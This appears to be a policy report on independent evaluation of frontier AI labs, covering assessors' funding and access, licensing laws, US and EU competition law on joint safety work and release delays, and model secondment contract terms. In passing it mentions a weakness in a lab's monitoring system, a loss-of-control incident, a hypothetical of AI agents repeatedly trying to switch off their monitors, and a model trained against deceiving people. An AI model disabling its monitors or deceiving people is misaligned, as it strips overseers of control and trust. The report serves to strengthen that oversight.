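The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If it kept a team of six at each of the four companies it studied in early 2026, it would need 24 people, or about half its workforce.

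Money is becoming less of a constraint for outside assessors. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry tasks, grew from 8 employees to about 30 this year. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs.

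Goodfire's work will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults, which could make models safer but looks more like consulting than outside scrutiny. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

METR is a non-profit that refuses labs' money but still needs their permission to work. It disclosed that its work on unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff, and some of the people involved in the evaluation have close personal relationships with lab employees. Disclosure lets readers judge the report with this in mind, but METR would still have no other lab to study if the current ones denied it access.

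The labs have enough bargaining power to give outside assessors little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days to evaluate Astra before its release, but gave it four. The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary AEF-1 standard states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its evaluation and disclosed the shortfall. It could have refused the job, but then it would not have tested the model before release at all.

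Pooled funding, which Anthropic favours, would stop a lab from punishing a critical assessor by ending its contract. An industry body could collect the money and accredit the assessors, as the Standards Authority might. However, the lab would still control access to its building and could keep out even a well-funded assessor.

### Whether any law requires labs to open their doors

American labs choose to admit outside assessors. NPR reported around the time of the voluntary White House accord that no law required third-party evaluations. The European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers engage outside evaluators.

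Several American proposals would give assessors official standing. Fathom, a policy non-profit, promotes independent verification organisations, which a government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, included the idea in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in the House of Representatives in July. OpenAI has said it supports that provision.

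California has gone further than Congress. In September its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws, one setting up a framework for such organisations and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI backed the bills. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards licensing verifiers.

Neither a licence certifying a tester's competence to the public nor a registry of testers a lab could hire by itself entitles an assessor to see training records. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, assessors who depend on labs for revenue may end up "rubber-stamping" models. But a strict licensed organisation can still lose work to a lenient one if labs can choose which to pay. The state would have to assign the assessor or guarantee a minimum level of access, as the FAA and the NRC do when they send in their own inspectors.

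California sued OpenAI in November, which gives the state another way to get information from inside the company. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 loss-of-control incidents, according to ITPro. Discovery could force OpenAI to hand over internal documents, possibly including assessors' unredacted reports, but it would be slower than an inspection.

### What one lab learns, the others may not

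The researchers who found the weakness in OpenAI's monitoring system gave OpenAI the details and published only a summary. If Google's monitors had a similar weakness, Google's engineers might not recognise it from that summary. METR's staff would know to look for it if Google let them work inside the company, but they would have to be careful about explaining how they knew.

METR's early-2026 report shows that a single assessor can compare several labs. OpenAI has instead given four assessors separate subjects and terms. Unless other labs admit the same people on similar terms, nobody will be able to tell whether a fault is specific to OpenAI or common to the industry. A review body could collect the lessons, remove trade secrets and circulate warnings, as INPO does for nuclear plants, but it would need each lab's permission to receive more than the public version of the assessments.

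Embedding outside assessors in a company does not supply reviewers who have trained a frontier model themselves. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the companies during their career. An assessor that hires former lab staff still lacks current knowledge.

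Apollo's six researchers will spend months inside OpenAI and learn a good deal about how a current model develops and which warning signs its engineers take seriously. This may make them much better at judging the next model, and it will also make them more attractive recruits for the labs. Those who stay in assessment will have watched a frontier model in training but not made the decisions themselves. The people who make those decisions every week still work for the labs, and none of OpenAI's four agreements brings in staff on loan from a competitor.

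## Competition law and the 2026 dispute over an exemption

When a lab lends a researcher to a review body it runs with its competitors, it has made an agreement with them, so competition law (antitrust law in the United States) applies. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the US government to waive part of that law so that labs could coordinate on safety.

A review body could do most of its work without an exemption. Existing law lets it borrow staff, pass on warnings and write tests. A joint decision by companies to hold back models carries much more legal risk, and a badly drafted agreement not to hire one another's secondees could be a crime.

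### How American courts judge agreements between rivals

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the Act only to unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning a court condemns them without asking how they affected the market. They include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers, or set "naked" limits on output, which are limits whose only purpose is to reduce competition. The Justice Department can prosecute them as crimes, with penalties of up to ten years in prison for an individual and a fine of up to $100 million for a company.

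Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices. The defendants can answer that it produced a benefit, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the benefit in a less harmful way, but plaintiffs usually lose these cases.

An ancillary restraint is one that would be illegal on its own but can avoid outright condemnation because it is reasonably necessary for a lawful project. For example, a baker who sells her shop may promise not to open another one next door, because otherwise nobody would pay much for the shop.

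| What the members do | How a court would probably judge it | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Share a vulnerability | Rule of reason, with little risk | Adding launch dates or product plans |
| Set a common test | Rule of reason | Designing the test so that outsiders fail |
| Delay releases together | Possibly illegal *per se* | A common date, or no specific danger to fix |
| Promise not to hire secondees | Rule of reason if the loan needs the promise | Covering other employees, or having no end date |

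### Sharing a vulnerability

Suppose Google finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models and tells OpenAI and Anthropic. Each can then fix its own model without any of the companies learning about another's prices or plans. A court would struggle to find any harm to competition.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, took this view of ordinary computer security in a joint statement in April 2014. They thought companies could exchange technical information about threats, such as the signature of a piece of malware, without much antitrust risk. Congress went further in 2015 and exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from the antitrust laws.

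The 2014 statement suits the sharing of jailbreaks and lists of suspicious accounts. It is less helpful for a warning that an unreleased model is unusually good at hacking, because the warning reveals part of a competitor's product plans. A legal analysis on Mondaq similarly treats discussion of capabilities and release timing as riskier under competition law than discussion of threats. Labs could limit such warnings to a clean team, a small, named group that may see a rival's confidential material if its members stay out of related commercial decisions.

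### Setting a common test

Courts usually treat technical standards as good for competition, because they make products easier for customers to compare. But members of a standards body may use a standard against a competitor. The Supreme Court has dealt with two cases of this kind, and both involved safety.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a boiler safety device sold by Hydrolevel, a newcomer to the market. An executive of the leading manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller, sat on the engineering society's boiler subcommittee. He and the subcommittee's chairman arranged for the society to issue a letter implying that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to discourage customers from buying them. The US Supreme Court held the society itself liable, even though it had neither approved the scheme nor profited from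 it.

A review body would run the same risk with its secondees. If a researcher on loan from one lab wrote an unfair report on another lab's model, the lab under review could sue both the body and the researcher's employer. The body therefore has a financial reason to recuse secondees who have a conflict of interest and to have its own staff approve every verdict.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed an association's annual meeting with new members to keep plastic pipe out of its widely used fire-safety code. Plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had to defend themselves under antitrust law, although they had broken none of the association's rules. Developers of open models could bring a similar claim if three closed labs adopted a test that no open model could pass and the labs could not give a good safety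 reason for it.

Congress has reduced the legal risk for some joint projects through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The research ventures in Majewski's sample registered under the original 1984 version. The act now covers joint research, testing and production, as well as some standards bodies. Courts must judge covered activities under the rule of reason.

Members of a joint venture can also limit the damages they might owe by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement. A private plaintiff that wins an antitrust case normally collects three times its loss, so a competitor that lost $40 million would receive $120 million. If the members gave notice, the competitor would receive only the $40 million, plus interest and legal costs. The government publishes the members' names and the project's general aims, so a venture cannot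 use this protection and remain secret.

Holland & Knight, a law firm that analysed the labs' options in 2026, calls the protection "only partial". The Act does not cover exchanges of price and cost information that the project does not reasonably require, or most agreements that restrict the members' other research. It protects a standards body only if the body's procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. Even then, the reduced damages protect only the body, not the companies taking part. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic alone wrote the Standards Authority's tests, the Authority would probably not qualify as a standards body.

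### Delaying a release together

If the three founding labs each had a new model ready and agreed to delay release by three months, customers would go without better products, but none of the labs would lose business to the other two. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a naked restriction on output, in which case even a compelling safety argument would probably not make it lawful.

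The labs would argue that competing with one another makes them all careless. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had barred its members from competing on price and claimed that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that they have to take that argument to Congress.

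A lab may delay its own model for as long as it likes and explain why in public. A review body could also tell a lab privately that its model had failed a test and let the lab decide whether to release it. The competition-law risk rises if the members promise to obey such verdicts, and it is highest if they discuss one another's launch dates.

Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement between labs to slow development collectively with one to fund safety research together while each lab sets its own timetable. The second agreement's wording would help the labs only if they kept to it. A plaintiff's lawyers would look for messages showing that the timetables were not independent.

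Encouragement from officials would not be enough to protect the labs from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that the federal government had known about and encouraged their scheme to raise petrol prices, and they lost. The companies that signed the White House accord would face the same difficulty if they agreed on release dates at their regular safety meetings. A binding government order would be different, because each lab would be obeying the government. Courts have also shielded some stock-exchange rules because the SEC supervised them, but the Standards Authority would lack that protection.

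No court has ruled on a safety delay agreed between AI labs, but a narrow one might survive a legal challenge. If several models shared a dangerous flaw, a two-week pause while the labs repaired it would be much easier to defend than an open-ended slowdown.

### Promising not to hire one another's secondees

A lab that fears losing a secondee will want the other members to promise not to hire that person. But labs compete for researchers as well as customers, and the promise reduces competition for researchers. This can lower their pay, much as price-fixing raises the price of a product.

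Google has faced a lawsuit over this before. In September 2010 the Justice Department sued Google, Apple, Intel, Adobe, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to cold-call one another's employees. Some of the companies were working together on products at the time, but the promises covered all their employees and had no end date. The companies settled, and in 2015 Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $415 million to end a separate lawsuit by employees.

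The settlement with the Justice Department still allowed promises not to solicit staff when a genuine collaboration reasonably needed them. Such a promise had to:

- identify the collaboration it served
- cover only employees whom the companies expected to work directly on it
- identify those employees with reasonable specificity
- end on a stated date or after a stated event

Those terms bound only the companies that settled, and only for a few years, but they are a useful guide for a secondment contract.

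The government's position has become tougher since then. In 2016 the Justice Department announced that it would prosecute naked no-hire agreements as crimes. In January 2025 the department and the FTC replaced their 2016 guidance with the *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers*, which repeat the warning. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against issuing the guidelines days before a change of administration. The agencies kept them after he became chair, and he set up a task force on labour markets that treats no-hire agreements as a priority. The rule comes from the Sherman Act, so it would still apply if the agencies withdrew the guidelines.

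Prosecutors have had little success in court. A jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive in 2022. In 2023 a judge acquitted six aerospace managers because their alleged agreement had so many exceptions that the companies kept hiring one another's engineers. These defeats make it unlikely that anyone would go to prison over a narrow clause in a secondment contract. Employees could still sue for triple damages, with a lower standard of proof than in a criminal case.

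The best precedent for a review body is *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), from the federal appeals court that covers California. Aya supplied nurses to a competitor, AMN, and promised not to solicit AMN's employees. The court treated the promise as ancillary to the collaboration, because AMN was unlikely to share work with a company that could recruit its staff. Aya therefore had to prove that the promise harmed competition, and it failed to do so.

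On this reasoning, the members of a review body could probably promise not to recruit a named researcher during the loan and for a few months afterwards. They could not safely promise not to recruit any of one another's researchers, because that is broader than the loan requires.

A court might also ask why the members needed to ban hiring when they could have banned only recruiting, which would stop other labs from approaching a secondee but still let the secondee apply to them. SEMATECH's promise would be easier to defend than either ban, because it bound only the consortium and left the rival chip makers free to hire one another's assignees.

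A clause that satisfies federal law can still fail in a California court. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a consulting firm's contract barred a client from hiring any of the firm's employees for a year. The client hired an employee who had never worked on its project. The state court refused to enforce the clause because it was too broad. It did not decide whether a narrower clause would have been valid.

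Secondees' pay creates a smaller problem. The 2025 guidelines warn that competitors who exchange information about wages may break the law. If the body reimbursed secondees' salaries, as SEMATECH did, it would have to keep each lab's bill hidden from the other labs.

### Guidance and advance opinions

Until December 2024, a lab could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the two agencies had published in 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies assessed joint projects and set out "safety zones" for projects they would rarely challenge. One zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market.

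The agencies withdrew these guidelines without replacing them, over Ferguson's dissent. The withdrawal did not change the law, since the guidelines never bound the courts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have been too large for the 20% zone anyway. But labs were starting to plan joint projects, and they lost the most detailed official account of how the agencies think about such projects. In September 2026, according to Mondaq, the Justice Department was considering updated guidance for AI safety work.

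A lab can still ask the Justice Department about a specific plan through the business review procedure. The lab describes what it intends to do, and the department replies with a letter stating whether it currently expects to challenge the plan. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it would not oppose a plan for energy companies to share information about cyber threats. The agencies can work quickly when they want to. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, they promised to answer questions about public-health projects within seven days.

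A review letter does not bind the FTC, the states or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its position. It also covers only future conduct, so labs would have to apply before their joint work began.

### The request for a waiver

In his essay, Amodei proposed that labs in democratic countries agree on checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety checks before going further. He also suggested joint limits on computing power and on using AI to improve AI. According to Holland & Knight, he acknowledged that some of this would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

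Elsewhere he described the request more modestly, as "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). But labs can already hold most safety conversations legally, and an agreement to limit how much computing power each may use would go far beyond conversation.

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and he saw no need for a waiver for the three companies to discuss it. His view is compatible with Amodei's, because Lehane was describing talks and Amodei also wanted a slowdown.

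Ferguson objected on 15 September. He stressed that he was giving a personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that the big labs wanted to make it harder for newcomers to challenge them.

A month earlier, Ferguson had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases as a sign of health, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Amodei considered that pace dangerous. Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, since a leading lab could profit from rules that slowed its rivals. But a lab with that motive can still be right about the danger, and Ferguson did not explain how labs could slow down together without an exemption.

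Other officials were more welcoming, though they did not offer an exemption either. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who held the job under President Biden, argued that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Both statements are reassuring about sharing information on threats, but neither permits labs to agree on a release date.

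The request became more public in the following weeks, and possibly more ambitious. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

Smaller companies feared they would have no say. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that the rules could not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

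A similar objection applies to safety programmes that only chosen companies can join. Through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Small security firms outside the programme had to protect their customers without a tool that some of their largest competitors were using. Anthropic had good reason to limit access, because criminals could have used the same model for attacks.

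One company can generally choose whom it supplies, so Glasswing faces less legal risk than a club whose members vote on whether to admit a competitor. But even a club's decision to exclude a competitor can be lawful. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying group's expulsion of a member was not automatically illegal. The member would first have to show that the group had market power or controlled something the member needed to compete. If customers or insurers came to insist on the Standards Authority's approval, a developer that the Authority shut out could argue that it met this test.

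### The Banks and Schiff bill

Congress was considering an exemption before Amodei asked for one. In June Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed adding one to the House's annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, filed a similar amendment to the Senate's defence bill on 13 July (Congressional Record, 2026).

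The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which the two senators introduced as a separate bill ten days later, would exempt two kinds of conduct:

- Companies could exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks, in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with those risks.
- Companies could agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI in order to reduce those risks, if they first sent written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

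The risks include help with weapons or hacking, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and theft by hostile foreign states. A shared test of whether models flatter their users would not qualify. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove it had met the conditions.

The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and calls it a "narrowly tailored" safe harbour. A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects conduct from liability if it meets stated conditions. "Narrowly tailored" describes the provision on sharing information better than the one on delays, which would permit most of the slowdown Amodei proposed two months later.

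The labs would have to notify the department of a delay but would not have to wait for its approval. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so a customer or smaller competitor might never learn what the labs had told the government.

The senators also weakened the government's power to intervene. Under the July amendment, the Attorney General could seek an injunction against companies that were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the later bill, companies that proved their good faith and exclusive purpose would be protected from an injunction, even if they harmed competition, unless the Attorney General showed that their conduct was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

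The most useful part of the bill for secondment is its definition of "assistance", which includes personnel, so a lab could lend a researcher to test for one of the listed risks. But under the "exclusive purpose" condition, no more than an insubstantial part of the activity may serve any other purpose. A lab that lent a researcher partly to bring back better methods, as INPO's members do, might lose the exemption. Ordinary antitrust law would then apply, but it does not forbid the loan.

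The bill does not mention no-hire agreements. It does bar competitors from using the provision on information and assistance to allocate a market, and prosecutors have described no-hire agreements as allocating the market for workers. A lab should therefore assume that its secondment contract would still need to satisfy the ancillary-restraint rule.

Google, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Heritage Foundation endorsed the bill. Gail Slater, a former head of the Antitrust Division, called the exemption "well crafted", so not all current and former antitrust officials think existing law is enough. Schnabel and Crane (2026) also supported it in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, arguing that antitrust law should not deter legitimate security work.

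It is unclear how, or whether, the exemption will become law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, but the final text may not include it. In late November, the House and Senate had still not agreed on a defence bill, though lawmakers hoped to pass one by the end of the year (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House version of the separate bill went to the Judiciary Committee in July. If Congress passes neither bill by early January, when its current term ends, the sponsors will have to start again.

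### When the law is a real obstacle

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a joint slowdown. The *Professional Engineers* decision undermines the labs' best argument, and a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not stop a competitor from suing. Such a suit is plausible, given that xAI brought an antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI in August 2025 over the use of ChatGPT in iPhones. It is therefore prudent for a lab to refuse to coordinate its release dates unless the law changes.

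Competition law is a much weaker reason for refusing to lend a researcher, report a jailbreak or help to write a test. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their information-sharing agreement in 2025 without an exemption. An exemption also would not change the lender's loss in the earlier loan example, because that loss included no legal costs.

Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports the Banks and Schiff bill, said that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". This is a good argument for the bill even if the legal danger is small, because a company's lawyers may advise against anything legally uncertain. In the meantime, outsiders can ask a lab that blames antitrust law which clause of the plan it considers risky, and whether it has requested a review letter.

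### How the European rules differ

An American exemption would not protect labs in the European Union, where all three founders of the Standards Authority sell their models. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition but exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must bring a real benefit, give consumers a fair share of it, include only indispensable restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. Companies normally judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies. If they are wrong, the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

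The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more specific than anything the United States now has. Under the guidelines, a technical standard is normally safe if anyone affected can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and outsiders can use it on fair terms. A separate regulation exempts many joint research projects, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25%. The Standards Authority could meet the conditions for standards by opening its committees to other developers, but its founders' combined market share might be too large for the research exemption.

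European regulators have already punished competitors for jointly limiting a technology. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. The agreement grew out of technical meetings, and the Commission considered some of the work done there legitimate. Members of an AI review body could make the same mistake by agreeing not to do more safety testing than the common standard required.

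No-hire promises are risky in Europe too. In June 2025 the Commission fined the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million in its first case against a no-hire agreement, which also covered other offences. Delivery Hero had bought a minority stake in Glovo, and their contract restricted the hiring of certain employees. The companies soon expanded this into a general understanding that neither would approach the other's staff.

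## Terms for lending staff and sharing secrets: a worked example

Competition law allows most loans of staff, so whether a lab lends a good researcher depends largely on the contract. The agreement below is for an invented review body, the Office, with five member labs, A to E. The Office has 40 permanent employees, who lead every review and sign every verdict. For three months each year, each lab also lends it a different senior researcher, and the Office schedules its most difficult reviews for that period. The terms assume that most of these people work in California, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

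### Pay, shares and loyalty

The lab remains the secondee's employer and keeps paying them. SEMATECH reimbursed its members for salaries, but all five labs here lend the same number of people, so reimbursement would mostly give the labs back their own money. It would also require the Office to know what each lab pays.

Employees owe their employer a duty of loyalty, so they must not work against its interests. A secondee who clears a competitor's model for release might seem to breach this duty. The lab therefore agrees in writing that honest work for the Office is never disloyal. Only the Office may give the secondee instructions about a review, and nobody at the lab may ask about one.

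The secondee receives the average bonus for their grade, because the lab's managers are not allowed to see the work and so cannot rate it fairly. They come up for promotion on the usual date and return to a job at the same level. If the lab dismisses or demotes them within a year, it has to convince an arbitrator that the loan played no part in the decision.

The agreement needs a separate clause on shares. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and so risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. Under the clause, a secondee's shares keep accumulating during the loan. The lab may not cancel them because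 of a review, or exclude the secondee when it arranges for staff to sell shares.

Those shares also give the secondee a stake in other labs' cases. If a secondee holds $2 million of Lab A's shares and a delay to Lab C's model raises the value of those shares by 1%, they gain $20,000. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the leader of an audit hold no direct shares in the company under review and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. This rule would not cover shares in a competitor. Selling the shares before the secondment is often impractical because shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly. The Office instead treats secondees as advisers who disclose what they own, and a permanent employee with no shares in any of the five labs leads the review.

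### Whose models a secondee may review

A secondee does not work on cases about their own employer or its closest rival. They cannot open the files on those cases, and the Office does not tell them when a model from either company arrives.

If each lab named its own closest rival, this rule could exclude every secondee from some cases. Suppose Lab A leads the market and the other four labs all name it. Their secondees would then have to stay out of A's cases, as would A's own, so no secondee could review the most advanced model in the industry.

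The outside members of the Office's board therefore name each lab's closest rival every year, and they may name any one lab as the closest rival of at most two others. This limit leaves at least two secondees who can review any lab's model. However, some of A's reviewers may come from fierce competitors, which is another reason for a permanent employee to lead.

### After the loan

After a secondee reads a lab's files, the lab will want a cooling-off period during which the secondee does no work that could use them. Brundage and colleagues recommend such periods for people moving in either direction between labs and auditors. The obvious version would bar the secondee from joining another lab for six months.

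That clause would be void in California. California's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024) voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession, with a few exceptions, and it applies to employees' non-compete clauses "no matter how narrowly tailored". It also covers contracts that the restrained person never signed, so the five labs could not avoid the ban by making the promise to one another. The same provision adds to the doubts about no-hire clauses.

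Signing the contract in another state would not help either. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, a void clause is unenforceable wherever the parties signed it. An employer that puts one in a contract commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue and recover legal fees. *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide by the law firm Seyfarth, describes an older loophole that allows the use of another state's law if the employee's own lawyer helped negotiate the contract. A lab that hired a lawyer for its secondee to use this loophole would still have to explain why section 16600.5 did not apply.

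A lab could also be sued for honouring a void clause as a courtesy. The guide's previous edition, Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), cites a 2010 case in which a company fired a new employee because of a non-compete clause in his old contract. The court allowed him to sue for wrongful termination.

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act (U.S. Code, *§ 1836. Civil proceedings*), a court can also order someone not to misuse a secret, but the order may not prevent that person from taking a job. Any conditions the court places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". If a secondee read Lab C's training records and then joined Lab D, Lab C could not block the move for that reason alone. If the secondee had copied the records the week before leaving, a court might keep them off a particular project, provided the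 order did not conflict with California law.

The agreement therefore restricts what work the lender assigns and leaves the secondee free to change jobs. For one month after the loan, the lender keeps the secondee on full pay but off any project that corresponds to what they read. This probably avoids the California ban, though no court has considered such a clause in a loan between AI labs. A training secret might stay valuable for six months, but the recalculated example below shows that a lender could hardly afford to restrict the secondee's work for more than one.

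### Reporting a danger

Suppose Lab A's secondee reads Lab C's monitoring records and finds that C's agents keep trying to switch off their monitors. C's managers know and plan to release the model anyway. To report this, the secondee may have to reveal a trade secret.

The U.S. Code's criminal provisions on trade secrets, which begin with *§ 1831. Economic espionage*, allow up to ten years in prison for stealing them for commercial gain. But section 1833 protects people from liability under any federal or state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't cannot recover extra damages or legal fees when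 it sues an employee it did not tell.

This would not fully protect the secondee, because the Office is a private body and its staff are not officials. C's plan may also be legal.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects some reports of danger even when no law has been broken. Under its labour provisions, a frontier developer may not stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, or punish them for doing so. California's *Labor Code section 1107* sets a high threshold for such a risk: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

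The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the boundaries of this group ambiguous. A secondee from Lab A may belong to the group at A but is not an employee of C. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law also leaves out external auditors.

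A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover independent contractors. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to fast-track it in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

The five labs therefore have to provide the missing protection themselves. Each promises not to sue or punish a secondee who in good faith reports a serious danger to the Office's safety officer or to any government official, even if no one has broken a law. The promise does not cover reports to the press, because the labs would probably refuse to sign if it did.

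The Office can copy its procedure from SB 53. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the law requires employers to provide an anonymous channel, update the person who reported every month, and send summaries to their officers and directors each quarter. The promise not to punish secondees who report matters more than anonymity, which would do little to protect them when perhaps three visitors had read the file.

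### Who owns what a secondee makes

In the late 1980s Mark Holodniy joined Stanford as a research fellow and signed a contract agreeing "to assign" his inventions to the university. His supervisor then arranged for him to work at Cetus, a small company that had developed PCR, a method of copying DNA. Before letting him in, Cetus made him sign a visitor's form stating that he "will assign and do[es] hereby assign" to Cetus whatever he invented because of his access.

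Holodniy spent nine months at Cetus, where he and Cetus employees worked out a way to measure HIV in blood. He then went back to Stanford, which obtained three patents on the procedure. Roche later bought Cetus's PCR business and sold HIV tests around the world. Stanford sued Roche for infringement in 2005.

A federal appeals court held that Holodniy had only promised to hand over his rights to Stanford later, while the words "hereby assign" in the visitor's form had transferred them to Cetus directly. Roche was therefore a co-owner of the patents, and Stanford could not sue it. Stanford lost again, on a different point, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular* (2011), usually called *Stanford v. Roche*. The justices held that a law on federally funded research did not automatically give the university its employees' inventions.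 They did not review the appeals court's reading of the two contracts, a reading that a writer for IPWatchdog thinks defies logic and precedent.

Holodniy was in much the same position as a secondee. A lab researcher has probably already assigned all future inventions to their employer, so a second assignment to the Office might transfer nothing. The Office therefore needs the lab's signature as well as the researcher's. Each lab "hereby assigns" to the Office its rights in any test or tool that its secondee makes for the Office. The clause covers copyright and confidential know-how as well as patents, because an AI test consists mostly of code and questions. The agreement also forbids a lab under review from making visitors sign its own form.

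The remaining ownership terms are as follows:

- Each side keeps what it owned before the loan. A lab lists any tools its secondee will bring, and the Office may use them only for reviews.
- The Office owns new tests and tools. Members get a free, permanent licence to use them for safety work.
- Outsiders get the same licence on the same day for a small fee, without the two-year wait that SEMATECH at first imposed.
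- Nobody gets a copy of the held-out tests, including the lab whose secondee helped to design them.

The last rule would achieve little if secondees wrote the questions and could remember them. Secondees therefore help design the method, but permanent staff write the final questions after the secondees leave.

### What a secondee may remember

Some technology contracts include a residuals clause, which lets a company use any confidential information its staff remember without notes. A lender would like such a clause, but it would alarm the lab under review, because a researcher with a good memory could take a training method back to their employer.

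The agreement sorts knowledge by where it came from. A secondee may use general skills, the Office's own methods and anything in a finding that every member has received. They may not use or pass on a reviewed lab's settings, data sources, unpublished results or plans. For example, a secondee who learns at the Office that a hacking test needs 50 attempts to give a reliable result can use that when working for their own employer, but they cannot use the exact reward that Lab C changed to stop its model deceiving people.

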